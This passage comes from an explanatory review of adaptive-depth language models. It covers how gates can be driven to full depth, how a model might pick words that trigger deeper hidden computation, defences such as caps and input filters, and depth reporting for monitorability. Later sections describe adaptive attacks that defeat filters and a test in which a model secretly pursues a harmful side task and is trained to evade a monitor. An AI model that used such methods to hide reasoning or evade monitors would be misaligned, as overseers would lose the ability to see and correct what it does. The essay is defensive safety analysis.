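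The GPT-2 result is the clearest example of a gate moving towards its cap. The original model always used six steps. After training it used nearly twice as many, but its average accuracy rose only from 47.59% to 47.66%. The extra steps may come from how You and colleagues prepared the gate. They tried every stopping point from step 3 to step 12 and trained the gate to stop at any that led to a correct answer. If steps 6 to 12 all did, the training didn't favour stopping at step 6 over a later step.

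But the same method left the Llama model slightly below six steps, so removing the penalty does not always lead to full depth. Removing it from Ouro's training also left the model at 3.19 loops, fewer than before the training. The other parts of the training had made its early loops more accurate, which reduced the benefit of continuing. Harder questions got more steps in one of the models from You and colleagues, but the correlation was only 0.30 on one question set and 0.26 on another, so difficulty accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in steps.

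Ning and colleagues found that a small penalty for longer reasoning made reasoning much shorter with no loss of accuracy, even though their reward for longer reasoning had a coefficient 1,000 times as large. Reasoning also never exceeded its previous maximum length. The training method rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same question. If all the answers are correct, length is the only difference between them, so rescaling magnifies even a tiny penalty. It might also magnify a slight accidental reward for depth.

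In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) rewarded a gate only for low prediction error on small algorithmic tasks. The gate learned to run more loops for longer additions rather than always running the maximum number. On a copying task, however, it learned a stopping pattern that gave worse answers than fixed schedules. Learned gates can work poorly even when developers try to make them work well. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) got useful loops from a converted Qwen model by setting their number by hand, but could not train a selector that chose the number well.

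### Learning words that open the gate

These experiments rewarded gates for stopping at the right time. Training could also change a model's wording, even if the gate never changes. Suppose a model starts its final line with either "So" or "Therefore", and "Therefore" makes the next pass run at full depth. If answers after "Therefore" are right 70% of the time and answers after "So" 60%, reinforcement learning will make "Therefore" more common, even if the model knows nothing about the gate. A compute penalty that lowered the reward for the deeper answers by more than 0.10 would make "So" more common instead.

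This argument is based on how the training works, and none of the experiments above tested it. It is plausible partly because adding certain fixed words to the input slows early-exit classifiers a little. The effect on a language model would depend on how often the useful word came just before a hard step, and on whether other words worked as well.

A model could learn to trigger full depth with its own outputs even if the gate's training signal were blocked from reaching the rest of the model. Kuo and colleagues blocked that signal, so it could adjust only the gate and could not train the model to produce hidden states that suited the gate. But in a model that writes text, the reward for a correct answer would still reinforce the words that came before it, including any that triggered full depth.

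### Choosing words on purpose

To control its depth deliberately rather than by habit, a model would need some internal estimate of how the gate will respond to different words, and that estimate would have to influence which word it writes. The model would also need a use for the extra depth at that moment.

There is some evidence that language models can sense and influence their internal states. In 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the internal pattern for a concept to Claude models' hidden states and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The models sometimes named the concept but usually did not. When told to think about a word while copying an unrelated sentence, they represented that word more strongly than when told not to think about it. Also in 2025, Ji-An and colleagues showed models example sentences labelled by how strongly each activated a particular direction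 in the hidden state. The models learned to report and shift their own activation along some directions, and did better with directions that had a clear meaning.

The second result is closer to controlling a gate, because Ouro's gate is a weighted sum of the hidden state and so responds to a single direction. But the researchers gave the models labelled examples, and a deployed model would not normally get labels showing how many loops each token had run. Neither study involved adaptive depth. None of the gate experiments described above tested whether a model could control its own depth through the text it chose, so they give no estimate of how reliable such control would be.

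A model's cache might still contain clues about depth. Some software generates one text at a time and, when a token stops early, reuses its last keys and values for the skipped loops, making those entries identical from loop to loop. Wu and colleagues found that properly computed entries would have differed from the reused ones by 13% to 26%, so a model could in principle detect where an earlier token stopped when processing later ones. They did not test whether a model uses this clue. The clue would disappear in a batch where stopped tokens keep running until the slowest one finishes.

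Compared with an outside attacker, a model has different advantages:

| | Outside attacker | The model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Available with white-box access | None while generating text |
| Practice | Can try many inputs and compare results | Training exposes it to an enormous number of gate decisions |
| Feedback on depth | Internal values, or response times | Perhaps indirect clues in the cache |
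| Timing | Writes the prompt before the answer begins | Can write a trigger just before it is needed |
| Wording | May use nonsense | Must usually produce an acceptable answer |

The model's greatest advantage over an attacker is probably that it can act throughout a long answer, while the influence of the attacker's prompt may fade. The attacker benefits most from having a clear objective. With white-box access, an attacker can directly maximise the number of layers used, whereas training changes how a model uses the gate only if the gate affects the reward.

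### Extra tokens and extra depth

A model could also get more computation by writing filler tokens, but these do not add depth. Suppose an ordinary 32-layer transformer writes 100 dots before its answer. Each dot is processed through all 32 layers, and the answer can draw on the results. The longest path is still 32 layers, because the dots are the same whatever the model computes and so carry no results back to the first layer. The dots could help the model check 100 options in parallel, but not perform 100 steps that each depend on the one before. If the model chooses between different words instead, its choices can carry results back to the first layer, where later computation can build on them.

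In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use a row of dots before the answer to solve number puzzles that they could not solve when they answered immediately. The puzzles suited parallel computation, and the models learned the method only from training examples designed to teach it.

Song and colleagues compared extra tokens with extra depth, using roughly four times the computation of an ordinary model in each case. One model had three "pause" tokens after every token of text, and another ran its layers in a loop.

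| Model size | Prediction error with pause tokens | Prediction error with loops |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 2.79 | 2.71 |
| 410 million parameters | 2.28 | 2.27 |

At the larger size, the difference nearly vanished, and the model with pause tokens averaged slightly higher on a set of standard tests (46.1% against 44.7%, without worked examples). Parallel work apparently helps as much as serial work for much of ordinary text prediction, so these scores are weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

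Shapiro tested such chains. The task was to read a scrambled list of rules, such as "Ben passes to Max" and "Max passes to Eve", and name the person reached after a given number of passes. Shapiro trained the looped model to do one pass per loop, and trained an ordinary model of the same size to write out each pass. The two performed about equally well on the chain lengths they were trained on. On chains of more than ten passes, the looped model was right 53% of the time and the ordinary model 2.5%. This was one artificial task, and the models had only half a billion parameters, but the loops did replace written steps that a monitor could have read.

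Filler could still help a model with a gate by giving it more chances at a deep pass. If each token had a 5% chance of a deep pass, 59 filler tokens would give a 95% chance of at least one. But a row of identical dots is very easy to predict, so a confidence gate would probably stop early on nearly all of them. Unpredictable filler would work better but would look much stranger to a reader.

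## Which defences limit computation, and what do they cost?

A hard limit on depth holds whether the extra computation comes from an attacker's prompt, a difficult question or the model's own text. Most other defences make slowdowns rarer without ruling them out. The table lists the main options from strongest guarantee to weakest.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
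| Shallower model, or the same number of loops for every token | Every token gets the same limited depth | Worse answers on hard inputs |
| Cap on layers or loops per token | No token exceeds the cap | An attacker can push every token up to the cap |
| Fixed token capacity in each block | Total computation stays constant | An attacker can take places from other tokens |
| Stopping rule chosen by a statistical test | Average results hold for inputs like those in the test | An attacker's inputs are not like those in the test |
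| Adversarial training, filtering or rewriting | Nothing | A better attack can succeed |

### A cap on each token

In the 32-layer model, 95% of tokens exit at layer 12 and 5% run to the end, for an average of 13 layers. If the operator makes every remaining token exit at layer 20, the average falls only to 12.4 layers, but the maximum falls from 32 layers to 20, or from 2,496 sequential steps to 1,560. An attack that pushed every token to the limit would then multiply the layers used by 1.6 instead of 2.5.

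A model with only 20 layers has the same maximum computation and no gate to attack. Developers accept the risk of a gate because they expect better answers for the same average computation, but they don't always get them. One gate that Wu and colleagues trained did no better than a fixed count of about three loops. Using the fixed count instead would have prevented any prompt from making the model loop more, without lowering quality.

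Gu and colleagues suggest designing for the worst case, for example with an early-exit network that guarantees a maximum depth per unit of time, however uncertain its predictions are. That would limit the operator's costs, but a limit over time is weaker than a cap on each token. For example, a limit of 1,300 layers per 100 tokens matches the average of 13 layers per token but still lets five of those tokens run all 32 layers.

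### Limiting what goes in or what comes out

To limit heavy computation, a cap has to apply before that computation starts. Gu and colleagues call a limit on the work entering a computationally heavy stage an admission cap, and a limit on the results leaving it an emission cap. Their main example is object detection, where software compares thousands of candidate boxes in an image and removes duplicates. When researchers lowered the maximum number of boxes the software could report from 300 to 10, the number reported under four attacks fell from 152–300 to 6–8. But common versions of the software compare all the candidates before they apply this limit, so the comparisons may have taken just as long. In contrast, limiting the number of objects entering a tracking stage cut that stage's time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds.

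The same distinction applies to a depth gate. It is an admission cap if the software stops after layer 20, but an emission cap if the software runs every layer and then reads the answer from layer 20, which saves no computation. Ouro's released code has an emission cap, since it always runs all four loops.

An emission cap may or may not limit hidden reasoning, depending on how the model caches its loops. Suppose the software runs four loops but always reads the output of loop 2. If each loop has its own cache, nothing from loops 3 and 4 can reach the text. If later tokens read the last loop's cache entries, the hidden chain keeps growing from token to token. This follows from the design, but nobody has tested how much a model would use such a path.

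Other common limits do not cap depth directly. A maximum answer length limits the number of forward passes but not the depth of each one. Under a time limit, the maximum depth depends on the chip, because a faster chip can run more loops in the same time.

### What a hard limit costs

A cap affects only the tokens that would have gone deeper, and these are often the hard ones. Accuracy can also drop abruptly. In tests by Najmuldeen and Mousavi, moving the exit of Llama 3 8B from layer 18 to layer 15 roughly halved its MMLU score. Gu and colleagues note that caps do little harm where the limited quantity has a natural maximum, such as the number of objects in a road scene. Reasoning has no such maximum, and the operator must choose a limit without knowing how hard the next question will be.

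An attacker may still be able to lower the quality of a model's answers when its computation is capped. If an altered prompt keeps the gate from stopping early, the model runs to the cap and then has to answer, even if its prediction hasn't settled. Gu and colleagues describe the same problem in other systems, where limits replace delays with cut-off answers, dropped data or refused requests. In one attack on a pipeline of several models, the defences either let throughput collapse or discarded 96.7% of the data. The equivalent loss for a looped language model is unknown.

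### Capping a shared total

If total computation is limited, the system must also decide how to divide it among users. *GateDrain* simulated this problem for small devices that send images to a shared cloud model when their own results are uncertain. Of the 50 clients, 25 were attackers, who used 250 identities between them to keep each identity within its individual allowance. Individual allowances, reserved capacity and priority for logged-in users barely helped legitimate users as a whole. With no defence, 99% of their cloud requests had delays below 1,738 milliseconds, compared with 1,600 milliseconds with these measures.

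A shared cap on all requests from users who had not logged in reduced the delay to 85 milliseconds. It allowed a burst of 20 requests and about 15 more per second, regardless of how many identities sent them. But it rejected 52.1% of the legitimate requests from these users, up from 2.8% without it. Rejected users got the small model's answer instead, and the estimated accuracy across all legitimate users fell from 89.7% with no defence to 85.5%. Attackers' requests still took up 59% of the cloud model's work.

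Gu and colleagues argue that a cap is better than a detector in one respect, because the operator's choice of threshold, not the attacker's effort, determines how much harm the cap does. That seems right for a cap on each token's depth but wrong for a shared cap, at least in this test. Under normal traffic, the same defence rejected only 1.2% of requests from users who had not logged in, so the attack caused nearly all of the harm. A fixed token capacity in a mixture-of-depths model has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since hostile text can take places that the user's text needed.

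### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, a network trains on altered inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly. Hong and colleagues first trained the image classifier VGG-16 on images altered to cause wrong answers. They then added the early exits and trained those on the same kind of image, on DeepSloth images, or on both. Efficacy is roughly the share of computation that the network skips.

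| Images used to train the exits | Efficacy and accuracy, normal images | Efficacy and accuracy under DeepSloth | Share of saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.77, 89% | 0.01, 13% | 1% |
| Altered to cause wrong answers | 0.61, 72% | 0.33, 70% | 54% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74, 72% | 0.44, 67% | 59% |
| Both | 0.61, 73% | 0.33, 70% | 54% |

Adversarially trained networks kept more than half of their computational savings and almost all of their accuracy under attack, so Hong and colleagues are a little harsh in concluding that adversarial training is not a countermeasure. The bigger objection is that every trained version lost 16 or 17 percentage points of accuracy on normal images, probably because they all shared the same adversarially trained base. Exits trained only on DeepSloth images also gave less protection against ordinary attacks. Under one that targeted all the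 exits together, accuracy was 14%, compared with 35% for a network trained against that attack.

Hong and colleagues suggest that operators could instead flag users whose inputs miss the early exits unusually often. This might catch someone trying to run up a bill, but probably not an attacker who needs full depth on only one token, because some ordinary tokens also reach full depth.

The results for text were worse. Coalson and colleagues trained patience-based classifiers on batches in which the attack had altered 20% of the sentences. Afterwards the classifiers almost never exited early, even on normal text. Efficacy fell from 0.24 to 0.04 on a task that tests whether one sentence implies another, and from 0.37 to 0.04 on film reviews. The attack could no longer slow these models down because they already used nearly all their computation without it.

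The researchers then made it easier to exit by requiring two agreements in a row instead of six. On film reviews, efficacy rose to only 0.08 at best, and the attack still cut accuracy from about 90% to 57%. On the implication task, a model trained on WAFFLE sentences reached an efficacy of 0.65, but its accuracy was 53% with or without an attack, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers.

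A kind of training that takes less computation worked better. Gu and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues trained early-exit BERT models on sentences with about 20% of the words randomly swapped or replaced with synonyms. Under the SlowBERT attack, this lowered the average exit from layer 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than on normal text. It also lowered accuracy on normal text by 8 to 18 points. An operator who accepted that loss might do as well with a smaller model that has no early exits.

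### Cleaning the input

Many WAFFLE sentences are ungrammatical, so Coalson and colleagues tried correcting them before passing them to the classifier. They gave ChatGPT 50 altered examples from each of two tasks and asked, "Can you fix all of these?"

| Task | Average exit layer, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 11.5 → 7.5 | 54% → 66% |
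| Do two questions mean the same? | 9.6 → 7.1 | 56% → 80% |

Rewriting removed much of the slowdown, though accuracy stayed below the 86% and 92% that the classifiers scored on unaltered text. Correcting only the grammar, with Grammarly, changed the average exit by at most 0.1 layers. The samples were small, and the attacker did not try to write sentences that would still cause a slowdown after rewriting. It is also odd to run a large chat model to save about four layers of a 12-layer classifier. Rewriting makes more sense when the system it protects uses much more computation than the model doing the rewriting. Even then, it would clean only the prompt, and a language model's gate also responds to the words the model writes.

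Gu and colleagues describe DefQ, an image filter based on JPEG compression that restored early exits for at least 85% of DeepSloth images. Its developers expected such filters to withstand attackers who knew about them. *GateDrain* tested twelve simple filters, including JPEG compression, added noise, reduced colour depth and random resizing, on a gate that normally sends 46% of images to the cloud. When the attacker ignored the filters, 86% of images still went to the cloud with the best filter. When the attacker took the filter into account, at least 99.8% did with every filter.

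The adapted attacks used two standard techniques. For random filters, the attacker averages over several random versions of the filter at each step and looks for a change that works on most versions. For filters such as JPEG compression, which have no useful gradient, the attacker applies the real filter but calculates the gradient as if the filter did nothing. Some filters also lowered the small model's accuracy on normal images by up to 6.1 points and raised the share of those images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

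*MOAT* (2026) proposes random transformations as a defence for adaptive vision transformers. It argues that any design is vulnerable if its computation depends smoothly on the input's content. If so, random transformations may hide the gate's sensitivity to the input from an attacker without removing that sensitivity. A convincing test would need an attacker who averages over the randomness, as in *GateDrain*.

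No filter can help if the attacker hasn't altered the input. In the *GateDrain* data, an attacker choosing among eight random, unmodified images would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that went to the cloud. The same probably applies to language models, where an attacker can ask hard questions.

### Raising a loop cap later

Hard limits are therefore the only defences here that can support a claim about maximum depth. In a looped model, however, the limit is usually a setting in the serving software, and anyone who can edit that setting can raise the limit in moments. Critics of looped models worry that a company could train a model to use many loops, deploy it with few, and raise the number when a competitor pulls ahead. An ordinary network is harder to deepen, because the developer has to add layers and train them, and the extra layers slow all later training.

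Defenders of looping reply that depth matters more than how a model achieves it. On this view, a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and may be easier because the second pass must reuse the same weights. But in arithmetic tests by Zhu and colleagues, some looped models did far more hidden calculation than an ordinary model of equal depth. The two sides are also partly addressing different questions, since defenders compare models at a given depth while critics worry about how easily that depth can change.

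How much a higher cap would add depends on training. Huginn still works well at 64 loops, twice its average in training, while Ouro gets worse beyond the four it was trained with. Kuo and colleagues studied this by training small looped models to add binary numbers of up to 19 digits, then testing them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits.

Models that always trained with 20 loops, or with exactly one loop per digit, were often accurate only over a narrow range of loop counts, and their answers could keep changing from one loop to the next. When Kuo and colleagues randomly varied the count by up to five loops during training, the models stayed accurate over a wider range, their answers settled sooner, and results varied less between training runs. Varying the count by up to ten loops kept the results steady but made the models less accurate than varying it by up to five.

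Training with random loop counts helps developers by making a model less sensitive to exactly when it stops, but this may also make the loop cap easier to raise. A model that works only at four loops has some protection against a raised cap, though further training could remove it. A developer who cites a loop cap as a safety measure should therefore also disclose which loop counts the model trained with and how it performs above the cap.

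### Reporting depth to outsiders

Outsiders cannot check a cap on a private model's computation, and so far companies have disclosed little about depth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to work with independent evaluators on regular reports of opaque serial depth. The evaluators could interview employees without needing to see the design. Employees would also have a way to report false statements to the evaluators.

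The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never releases. Redwood Research wants prototypes included partly because a company loses less by abandoning an unreadable design early. Companies would also publish how they calculate depth and apply the same method to open models, so that they could report, for example, that their model is "three times as deep as" a known model. A company that rearranged the circuit to get a lower figure for its own model would have to use the same rearrangement on the open one.

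Redwood Research asks for a rough distribution of depth across a company's models. Ideally, this would include the greatest depth of any model in more than trivial use and the depth of the models that employees use widely. Without the maximum, a company with nine shallow models and one very deep one could give a reassuring summary even if it used the deep one for its most sensitive work.

The same problem arises within a single adaptive model, because depth also varies from token to token. Suppose a model built like Huginn normally runs eight loops, runs 12 on its hardest ordinary tokens, and has a cap of 64. If each layer takes about 78 steps and the caches are separate, a typical token takes about 2,800 steps, a hard one 4,100, and one that reaches the cap 20,300. Reporting only the typical figure would understate the maximum by a factor of about seven. The distribution of depths is still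 useful, because it shows how much of the model's ordinary work depends on deep passes and how far an attack could push depth above its normal range.

Depth is also an incomplete measure of hidden communication. Redwood Research points out that AI agents could exchange parts of their key-value caches, which people cannot read, with only a small increase in depth. It proposes tracking what models can do without written reasoning, either alongside depth or instead of it. A new design that improves this ability much more than overall ability would be a warning sign.

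### Testing a depth-based safety claim

A developer who claims that a model is safe because it does little work per token should first state the limit on that work, where the software enforces it, who can change it, and whether the cache lets a chain of computation continue past it. With full access to the gate, the developer should then try to reach the limit on the first token and throughout long answers. Some tests should ask the model to write text that increases its own depth. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting a count of the work done alongside any running time, because running times depend on the hardware. For a depth gate, the natural count is layers or loops per token, including the highest value for any token.

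A failed attack shows only that one method did not work. A more reliable test is to switch off the gate, run every token at the maximum depth, and measure what the model can do without written reasoning. This covers attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as they work only by adding depth. Repeating the test with a higher cap would show how much the conclusion depends on the cap. The developer should also report how many ordinary answers the cap makes worse, because the company will be tempted to raise a cap that harms many of them.

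Testers still need to measure whether extra depth helps a model hide something. Redwood Research describes a suitable test, in which a model does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful side task, and a monitor reads its reasoning. Testers would first simply tell the model not to get caught, then improve the prompt, and then train the model to evade the monitor. With an adaptive model, they could run each version at its usual depth and again with every token at maximum depth. If the model completes the side task undetected more often at maximum depth, results from its usual depth cannot support the safety claim.
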